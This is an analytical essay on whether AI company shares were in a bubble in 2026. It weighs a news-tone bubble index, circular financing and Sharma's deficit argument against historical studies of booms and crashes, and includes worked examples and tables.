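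In 2000 much of the money for the boom came from selling new shares and from lending to telecommunications companies. Equipment makers such as Lucent also lent customers money to buy their equipment. Today's largest cloud companies have paid for much more out of their own profits, but they are increasingly borrowing. Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International, points to these companies' rising net debt in a *Foreign Affairs* article summarised in 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026). Commitments that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets, such as some leases, could add about $3 trillion over ten years.

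Sharma also worries about circular financing, in which technology companies invest in AI firms that then buy their products. Henrikh puts the total at more than $800 billion. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI firm, which spends it all on chips that cost the chip company $2.5 billion to make. The chip company reports $10 billion in sales and $7.5 billion in gross profit, although the money was originally its own. If investors expect such a deal every year and value the company at 30 times its profits, the deals could add $225 billion to its market value. If the AI firm fails, the chip company will have given away chips that cost $2.5 billion to make.

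Circular deals are not necessarily deceptive. If the AI firm uses the chips to build a service that outside customers pay for, the chip company has made a good investment. The danger is that the chip company's reported sales look the same at first whether or not those customers eventually come.

The most unusual part of Sharma's argument is that the government deficit accounts for more than half of US corporate profits. Sharma bases this on an accounting rule named after the economists Michał Kalecki and Jerome Levy, under which total profits equal investment plus the government deficit, the trade surplus and dividends, minus household saving. In 2000 the government was running a surplus, which by the same rule reduced profits.

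That contrast is a reason to treat today's profits with some caution, but it is easy to read too much into Sharma's figure, because the rule behind it is true by definition and doesn't show what would happen if the deficit shrank. Households might save less, or lower interest rates might encourage investment, and either would replace some of the lost profits. Sharma expects any trouble to start in the bond market, where worries about government debt could push up long-term interest rates and make it harder for AI companies to borrow. Before the dot-com crash, the Federal Reserve made borrowing more expensive by raising its main rate from 4.75 to 6.5 per cent between June 1999 and May 2000.

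### The fall of autumn 2026

In September, apparently around the middle of the month, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported that some Wall Street analysts thought the AI boom was ending. In early October, prominent investors still disagreed about the timing. 虎嗅网 reports that Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, warned of a classic bubble close to bursting, while Mike Novogratz, founder of the financial company Galaxy Digital, thought the bubble was huge but the mania had not yet peaked.

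In October, bettors put the chance of a collapse at 10 per cent by the new year and 21 per cent by the middle of 2027, according to Henrikh, who does not define "collapse". These odds do not contradict the study's 97 per cent, since a bubble can last a long time.

The main fall came after the end of September. Krugman describes 30 September as just before the "meltdown", and wrote on 23 November that investors had begun taking warnings of a bubble much more seriously over the previous few weeks. He judged that AI shares had fallen less by then than dot-com shares did in their whole crash, but by an amount roughly comparable to its first stage. On 27 November 中财网 reported that Nvidia was about 48 per cent below its peak and that the Nasdaq had fallen substantially, but it did not give the date of Nvidia's peak or the size of the Nasdaq's fall.

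The study's reading is for September, but London Business School did not publicise it until 25 November, after much of this fall in prices had happened. The coverage does not show when the economists computed the reading. If it uses articles from the whole month, they cannot have finished it before the end of September, and they may still have been working on the paper while prices were dropping.

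The reading could still be an early signal, because journalists wrote the September articles before the main fall. But that is true only if the economists settled their method without being influenced by what happened in October and November. Their three models gave very different answers, and a falling market makes 97 per cent look like a more natural headline than 40. Either way, investors could not have used the reading to sell in September. A high reading for November would be less impressive, since by then the press was reporting the fall itself.

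Krugman, who doesn't use the index in his own assessment, thinks AI shares were probably in a bubble. He is less confident than he was about US housing in 2005, because AI is a radically new technology that may not follow historical patterns. He considers whether AI could justify high share prices by making the economy grow much faster or by shifting income from workers to company owners. So far, US productivity is growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average, but workers' share of national income has already fallen.

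Faster productivity growth would not rule out a bubble. In the late 1990s US productivity grew by about 2.5 to 3 per cent a year, nearly twice its average rate over the previous two decades, and technology shares collapsed anyway. The economy kept most of the benefits of the internet, even though many of the companies investors had backed went bankrupt.

Krugman's main argument is similar. Even if AI greatly increases total profits, today's leading companies may not earn them. They face growing competition, including from Chinese models that anyone can download and run, which offer most of the performance at a fraction of the cost. Investors have valued the leaders as if each will become another Microsoft, with decades of large profits, but some may turn out more like WorldCom.

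This is a good reason to expect some of the companies to fail, but it does not quite show that their shares were overpriced. Suppose a share has a 20 per cent chance of being worth £900 and an 80 per cent chance of being worth £25. Its fair price, ignoring any extra return for risk, is 0.2 × 900 + 0.8 × 25 = £200. Even at that price, the most likely outcome is a fall of almost 90 per cent. To establish that AI shares were in a bubble, Krugman would need to show that investors overestimated either the chance of success or its value.

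The same reasoning applies to the 48 per cent fall in Nvidia's shares. A bubble may have been bursting, or investors may have learned something in the autumn that made large future profits less likely. The fall alone does not show which happened, so it does not confirm the September reading.

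## What other studies of booms and bubble warnings found

The bubble index can work only if journalists write differently during bubbles. *Bubble Beliefs*, an October 2025 working paper by Robin Greenwood of Harvard and Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School, casts doubt on this. It found that the press rarely used the word "bubble" about US companies whose shares soared and then crashed, even during the crash, according to the abstract in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025).

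In November 2025, O'Mahony wrote in *The Irish Times* article *Could all the AI bubble warnings actually be a positive?* that markets worried about being in a bubble tend not to be in one. The new study it cites for this is *Bubble Beliefs*, so the two claims rest on the same evidence.

### Shares that soared and then crashed

Greenwood and Stolborg found 5,306 boom-and-bust episodes between 1980 and 2023, as Powell explains in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* (2026). To qualify, a share had to double within a year, trade at more than five times the company's annual sales or book value (its assets minus its debts), and still be rising that month. It then had to fall by at least half within 24 months.

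Klement adds in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* that the price had to double within the last six months. Under that rule, a share that rose from £50 to £100 in six months and then fell back to £50 would count as having crashed, although anyone who bought before the boom would have lost nothing.

The economists then looked at what professionals believed when each share was at its peak.

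| Measure at the peak | Boom-and-bust shares | Market average |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' forecast of the return over the next year | 52% | About 35% |
| Analysts' forecast of long-term earnings growth per year | More than 30% | Less than 15% |
| Shares that investors had borrowed and sold, betting on a fall | About 5% | More than 5% |

Analysts were optimistic about almost everything, since even 35 per cent is more than three times the typical annual return on US shares. They were most optimistic about the shares that were about to halve, and only 7 per cent of forecasts for those were negative.

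The low level of bets against these shares may understate how many investors doubted them. Investors have to borrow shares to bet on a fall, and the borrowing fees were high throughout the boom and highest near the peak. Powell attributes the high fees to a shortage of shares to borrow, which may have kept some doubters from betting.

Other doubters bought the shares anyway. In *Nobody warns you before a bubble bursts*, Powell cites a 2004 study by Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, which found that hedge funds held unusually large amounts of technology shares during the dot-com bubble and sold many of them skilfully. An investor who recognises a bubble and hopes to profit from it has little reason to warn anyone.

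Journalists wrote more about the companies as prices rose, but fewer than 10 per cent of articles contained words such as "bubble" or "overvalued". That proportion did not increase once the crash began. GameStop, a video game retailer whose shares soared in 2021, was an exception, because journalists called it a bubble at the time.

Yahoo, an internet company whose shares peaked in January 2000, was more typical. According to Klement, talk of a bubble in Yahoo grew about a year before the peak. By the time the price collapsed, the share of articles that mentioned a bubble had fallen to about half its 1997 and 1998 level, and it recovered only in 2003, after the crash was over.

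### Rare warnings can still be informative

The press figures cover only shares that crashed, 5,306 in all. They show that most of these crashes came without a warning, but not whether shares with warnings were more or less likely to crash than shares without them.

Suppose 300 shares double and reach extreme valuations, and 200 of them crash. Journalists warn prominently about 20 of those 200. Whether such warnings help predict crashes depends on how often journalists also warn about the 100 shares that don't crash.

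| | Few warnings about shares that did not crash | Many warnings about shares that did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about shares that crashed | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Warnings about shares that did not | 4 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| Crash rate with a warning | 83% | 56% |
| Crash rate without one | 65% | 68% |

In both columns, 90 per cent of the crashes come without a warning. But a crash is more likely after a warning in the left column and slightly less likely in the right. O'Mahony's conclusion holds only if the real figures resemble the right column, and the published accounts of the paper do not include the figures needed to check this.

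Greenwood and Stolborg included booms that did not crash when they tested whether beliefs predict crashes, and found that optimism does. When analysts' growth forecasts were one standard deviation higher, the probability that a share's price would halve rose from 67 to 75 per cent. High fees for borrowing shares also predicted crashes, but the number of shares that investors had borrowed and sold did not.

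O'Mahony also reports, from the same paper, that heavier press coverage went with a slightly lower risk of a crash. This is not evidence that warnings point to a lower risk, because the result concerns how much journalists wrote, and a company can attract a lot of coverage for its products, its legal disputes or its size. Large, heavily covered companies also tend to have steadier share prices than small ones.

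Powell nevertheless applied the idea to AI in January 2026. US Google searches for "AI bubble" had soared in 2025, peaked in early November and then largely faded. Powell argued that November had probably been the safer moment, because the danger rises when people stop asking about a bubble. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 only partly fits this argument. It came after the searches faded, but according to Grotteria, press coverage of a bubble had increased again by September. If AI shares were in a bubble, the press coverage resembled GameStop's more than Yahoo's.

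Analysts behaved much more like those in the 5,306 episodes. By Powell's count, 277 of the 334 analysts covering the world's seven largest companies (83 per cent) rated them a buy, and five of the companies had no sell ratings. Journalists and analysts were therefore giving opposite signals, and Greenwood and Stolborg's results suggest that the analysts' optimism was the worrying signal.

### Lamont's argument that bubbles are noisy

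In *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*, the fund manager Owen Lamont disagrees with the idea that talk of a bubble is a good sign. He is responding to Cathie Wood, head of the investment firm ARK. In November 2025 Wood said that widespread worry about AI reassured her because the technology bubble of the 1990s had been very different.

Lamont's earliest examples are the South Sea and Mississippi bubbles, which both peaked around 1720. The two companies' shares rose about tenfold within months and then lost between 70 and 90 per cent of their peak value, according to the Chicago Fed. People at the time celebrated and condemned both booms in poems, songs, essays and letters. Quinn and Turner's *Boom and Bust* dates the use of "bubble" for financial markets to 1719, when writers such as Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift applied it to new companies they considered worthless and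 deceptive.

*The New York Times* reported on the argument over share prices for months before they peaked in September 1929. A broker defended speculation in February, a speaker warned businessmen about a speculative mania in April, and senators argued over a "speculative orgy" in June. Hardly anyone used the word "bubble", so counting it would have missed the debate, but a language model that scores articles for speculation should detect it.

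By the late 1990s, journalists used the word "bubble" constantly. James Mackintosh of *The Wall Street Journal* counted almost 6,000 mentions in 1999. Mentions peaked in 2002, after most of the market's fall, so they would have been a poor guide to when to sell.

These examples refute Wood's claim about the 1990s, but they do not establish Lamont's stronger claim that widespread talk of a bubble is a sign that one is occurring, because they all come from famous bubbles. Lamont would also need to show that people talked about bubbles less at other times, and he acknowledges that he has not done a rigorous analysis over time. This is a serious gap because, according to the crying-wolf result, *The Economist* warned of trouble in every month of 170 years.

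Some of his evidence even fits the pattern of Yahoo. The mood at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos became more cheerful as the crash approached. In February 1999, reports from the meeting were full of talk about a bubble, and Bill Gates was bewildered by the price of internet shares. A year later, six weeks before the Nasdaq peaked, a Goldman Sachs strategist told the meeting that US shares were not overvalued, and a conductor led the participants in Beethoven's "Ode to Joy".

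In another of his examples, the economist Franco Modigliani said in March 2000 that he had begun selling shares about a year earlier and had no regrets. The Nasdaq had roughly doubled in the meantime, so selling early looked costly, but by October 2002 the index was at less than half its March 1999 level.

When Lamont wrote the article in early 2026, he did not think US shares were in a bubble yet, although he took the headlines as a sign that one was forming. In November, 中财网 reported that he had raised his probability of a bubble to 70 per cent. The press was full of bubble talk both times, so the talk alone cannot have changed his mind.

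### Single companies and whole markets

Lamont acknowledges the apparent conflict with Greenwood and Stolborg, and points out in a note that they studied individual shares. Most articles about a company report its results, its products or a change of chief executive. Discussion of whether investors are behaving irrationally usually appears in articles about the market as a whole.

Suppose a newspaper publishes 400 articles about technology companies and their shares in a month. A bubble is mentioned in 19 of the 380 articles about single companies (5 per cent) and 12 of the 20 about the market as a whole (60 per cent). In total, 31 articles mention one, or about 8 per cent. Greenwood and Stolborg, reporting that fewer than 10 per cent of articles mention a bubble, and Lamont, replying that everyone was talking about one, could both be right, because most articles about the whole market mention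 it.

The level of warning and the change in it are different measures. With the same numbers, if only 20 per cent of the market articles had mentioned a bubble a year earlier, the total would have been 19 + 4 = 23 articles, or 6 per cent. The share of market articles mentioning a bubble would have tripled since then, but the overall figure would have risen by only two percentage points and would still be low. The bubble index compares each month with earlier months, so it could detect a change of this size if the figure is usually steady.

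The 5,306 episodes also give every company equal weight. They average more than 120 a year, so most cannot have been famous, and newspapers have little reason to warn the public about a small company whose shares have doubled. Newspapers have more reason to warn about a boom that involves the world's largest companies, so Greenwood and Stolborg's figure for the typical share is weak evidence about how journalists treat a boom like the one in AI.

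Klement's *The power of narratives in the US stock market* describes a study by Dat Mai and Kuntara Pukthuanthong of the University of Missouri, who examined more than two million articles published since 1871 in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*. When articles about panic became unusually common, US shares returned an average of 5.5 per cent more than normal over the following 12 months.

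The bubble index's common factor may partly reflect general anxiety. If fearful news coverage tends to precede good returns, an index that mixes fear with signs of speculation is combining two signals with different meanings. Mai and Pukthuanthong avoided this by treating panic and stock-market bubbles as separate subjects. The economists who built the bubble index could also separate them, by removing articles about panics and checking whether their 22 bubbles still stand out.

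### Industries whose shares doubled

A fairer way to judge whether booms end badly is to select them by their price rises alone and then see what happened. Robin Greenwood, co-author of *Bubble Beliefs*, did this with Shleifer and You in *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), in response to Fama's challenge to find a systematic way of identifying bubbles. They divided US shares into 48 industries and looked for every industry that had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a gain of at least 50 per cent over five years.

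They found 40 such run-ups between 1928 and 2012. Of these, 21 ended in a crash, which they defined as a fall of at least 40 per cent from any point in the following two years.

Fama was right about average returns. In the two years after a run-up, the average industry returned zero, the same as the market. But the industries that crashed returned −42 per cent on average and the others +46 per cent, so few investors would have earned close to zero.

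The economists then varied the size of the run-up, and repeated the exercise with broader sectors in other countries from 1987 to 2012.

| Minimum rise over two years, outright and relative to the market | US run-ups | US crash rate | Foreign run-ups | Foreign crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all periods) | | 14% | | 24% |
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
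| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

The crash rate rises steadily in both samples, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The exact figures at the bottom are much less certain. The US rate of 80 per cent is 12 crashes out of 15, and even if all 15 were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 55 to 93 per cent. They were not, because several industries often boomed together. For instance, the 1929 crashes include cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities, and those around 2000 include four technology industries.

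The software industry shows how little a doubling reveals on its own. It qualified three times:

| Run-up first qualified | Return over the next two years | Largest fall in that time |
|---|---|---|
| August 1978 | +128% | 25% |
| October 1992 | +42% | 8% |
| March 1999 | −36% | 60% |

Investors who avoided software stocks after they first doubled would have missed one of the best investments of the period. Even in 1999, software stocks rose another 59 per cent over 11 months before peaking. Across all 21 crashes, stocks in the average industry rose another 30 per cent over six months before peaking. Fama's demand that somebody predict when a bubble will end therefore remains largely unmet, although the size of the rise helps predict whether a crash will follow within two years.

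Other information improves the forecast. Compared with run-ups that did not crash, those that did more often had rising volatility, a price that accelerated towards the end, and larger gains among newer companies than older ones. More companies had also sold new shares. In March 1999, 48 per cent of software companies had gone public or increased their number of shares by at least 5 per cent within the past year. The price of the whole market had usually risen relative to its earnings too. Heavy trading was common in both groups, so it did not help to tell them apart. Sales growth did not help either in the US sample.

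These signs conflict for AI. Sales of new shares were probably a weaker warning sign in 2026 than in 1999, because the largest cloud companies have relied on profits and debt. But the whole market was almost as expensive relative to its earnings as it was in 1999. Nvidia's revenue growth also offers limited reassurance, since industries with fast-growing sales crashed about as often as others.

### Does a boom predict a crash, or just larger swings?

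Goetzmann and his co-authors repeated this test with industry data up to 2024 and with older data from 1871 to 1938. They found 48 run-ups in the modern sample and 52 in the older one. In both samples, prices were roughly flat on average after the run-ups, as Greenwood and colleagues had found. The older data are especially useful because they include decades that Greenwood and colleagues had not examined when they chose their definitions.

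They interpret the higher crash rate differently. Among industries that had doubled within 12 months, they found that a crash was much more likely than usual over the following year, but so was another boom. Industries that double tend to be volatile, and volatile industries have more extreme outcomes of both kinds. On this view, a doubling gives investors reason to expect large swings, but no particular reason to expect them to be downward.

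Greenwood and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation. They found that a run-up raised the chance of a crash even among industries with the same past volatility. The chance of a further boom, which they defined as a gain of at least 40 per cent above the return on safe government debt, did not rise with the chance of a crash. Such booms followed 18 per cent of US run-ups of 100 per cent and 13 per cent of those of 150 per cent.

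Their definitions partly explain this. An industry counts as having crashed if it falls 40 per cent from any point within two years, but it counts as having boomed only if the gain remains at the end of the two years. Computer hardware rose 113 per cent after it qualified in March 1999 and then fell 68 per cent, and the economists count the crash but not the boom. They would have found more booms if they had measured them as they measured crashes, using the largest rise from any point.

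Both groups found that a large fall is more likely than usual after a doubling, so their disagreement matters less to somebody who only wants to know how likely a fall is. It matters a great deal to an investor deciding whether to sell, because a high chance of a crash is easier to accept alongside an equally high chance of another large gain.

Goetzmann and his co-authors counted how often a large three-year rise in the US market as a whole was followed by another rise of the same size within five years, and how often prices fell back to where the rise had started.

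| Rise over three years | Months that qualified, 1792–2024 | Followed by another such rise | Followed by a full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 394 | 144 (37%) | 50 (13%) |
| At least 75% | 158 | 30 (19%) | 29 (18%) |
| At least 100% | 65 | 7 (11%) | 10 (15%) |

They conclude that, at every threshold, booms are more likely to lead to further booms than to full reversals, but the bottom row of their counts contradicts this. That row has too few independent cases to support a conclusion either way, because neighbouring months belong to the same historical event and all ten reversals could come from a single crash.

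A full reversal is also a demanding test. If a market rises from 100 to 200 and then falls by 40 per cent, it ends at 120, still above where it started, so Goetzmann and his co-authors do not count a reversal. Greenwood and colleagues would count the same fall in an industry as a crash. These definitions explain much of the difference between "bubbles are extremely rare" and "half of all run-ups crash".

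### Technologies that needed construction

William Gildea, who studies the economics of AI, started with technologies instead of prices. He examined nearly 800 from the past three centuries and found about 200 that had a boom and, like AI, required large physical construction. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and US nuclear power in the 1970s. Warren and Gildea report that share prices in the busts fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak.

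The median fall among the busts was 58 per cent, so only about half of them were that severe. If Gildea had share prices for all 150 or so busts, about 75 of the 200 booms ended in a fall of at least 58 per cent. Judged by this record alone, the chance of a fall that large is therefore about 38 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a bust of any size.

Measuring from the peak also makes a bust look worse than it was for most investors, because nobody knows the peak at the time. US software shares fell 60 per cent from their peak after the 1999 run-up, but an investor who bought when the industry first qualified as a run-up had lost 36 per cent two years later.

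The article does not define a boom or a bust, and both definitions could affect the result. Gildea's rate of three in four could also be too high if failed booms are better recorded than successful ones. However, his sample is much larger than those of studies that begin with famous bubbles.

Warren and Gildea also find that, besides relying on outside money, AI resembles many of the earlier busts in having publicly traded companies devoted entirely to the new technology. The main difference is demand. Past busts usually happened after companies had built ahead of paying customers, but Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service.

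That margin will not last unless revenue grows very fast. Revenue would have to grow by 64 per cent a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. If today's yearly cost is 100 and revenue is 143, two years of such growth would bring revenue to about 385, which implies that the yearly cost will rise to roughly the same figure. Growth of 40 per cent a year, which would be very good in almost any other industry, would bring revenue to only 280, covering 73 per cent of the cost and leaving a large loss.

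Some of the revenue may also come from AI firms spending investors' money, as in circular deals, and that revenue would shrink if the boom ended. However, companies can cancel orders for chips that have not arrived, which would reduce future costs for data centre owners but hurt Nvidia.

### The studies compared

The table sets these studies beside the one behind the bubble index.

| Study | Sample | Selection rule | Signal | Outcome | Implication for AI shares |
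|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble index | 22 bubbles in ten countries | Known bubbles | Tone of *The Economist* | Whether a month was in a bubble | 97% or about 40% probability of a bubble in September 2026 |
| Greenwood and Stolborg | 5,306 episodes in US shares, 1980–2023 | Doubled at a high valuation, then halved | Analysts, short sellers and the press | Fall of 50% within two years | Analysts' optimism is a bad sign; the meaning of press warnings is unclear |
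| Lamont | A few famous bubbles since 1720 | Fame | Public discussion | None measured | Talk of a bubble is no reassurance |
| Greenwood and colleagues | 40 US and 107 foreign run-ups | Doubled in two years and beat the market by 100 points | Size and character of the rise | Fall of 40% within two years | About 50% chance of a crash if AI shares met the rule |
| Goetzmann | US market since 1792, industries since 1871 | Large price rise | The rise itself | Further boom or reversal | Large swings in either direction |
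| Warren and Gildea | About 200 technology booms over three centuries | Boom that required physical construction | Funding and demand | Bust, and fall from the peak | Three in four similar booms ended in a bust, but demand is stronger this time |

Four of the six samples include the dot-com bubble among many other episodes, and Lamont discusses it at length. Gildea's sample very likely includes it too, given the telecommunications networks companies built in the 1990s. When the studies agree that AI shares were at risk, some of that agreement comes from counting the same crash several times.

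The run-up studies also set a benchmark for the bubble index to beat. When a US industry's share prices double relative to the market, its chance of a crash rises from 14 to 53 per cent, and anyone can see that doubling in a table of share prices. Journalists write about speculation when prices have soared, so the index may largely repeat what prices already show. Its 74 per cent ranking accuracy does not settle this, because most normal months were quiet and prices alone might also have distinguished them from bubbles.

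Greenwood and colleagues' list would allow a better test. All 40 of their US run-ups began between 1928 and 2008, a period *The Economist*'s archive covers. The economists behind the index could score the magazine's articles about each industry in the month it qualified, and check whether the 21 run-ups that crashed had higher scores than the 19 that did not. If the magazine's tone helps distinguish bubbles from profitable booms, the tone of its software articles should be more alarmed in March 1999, during the dot-com bubble, than in August 1978 and October 1992, during two booms that made investors money.
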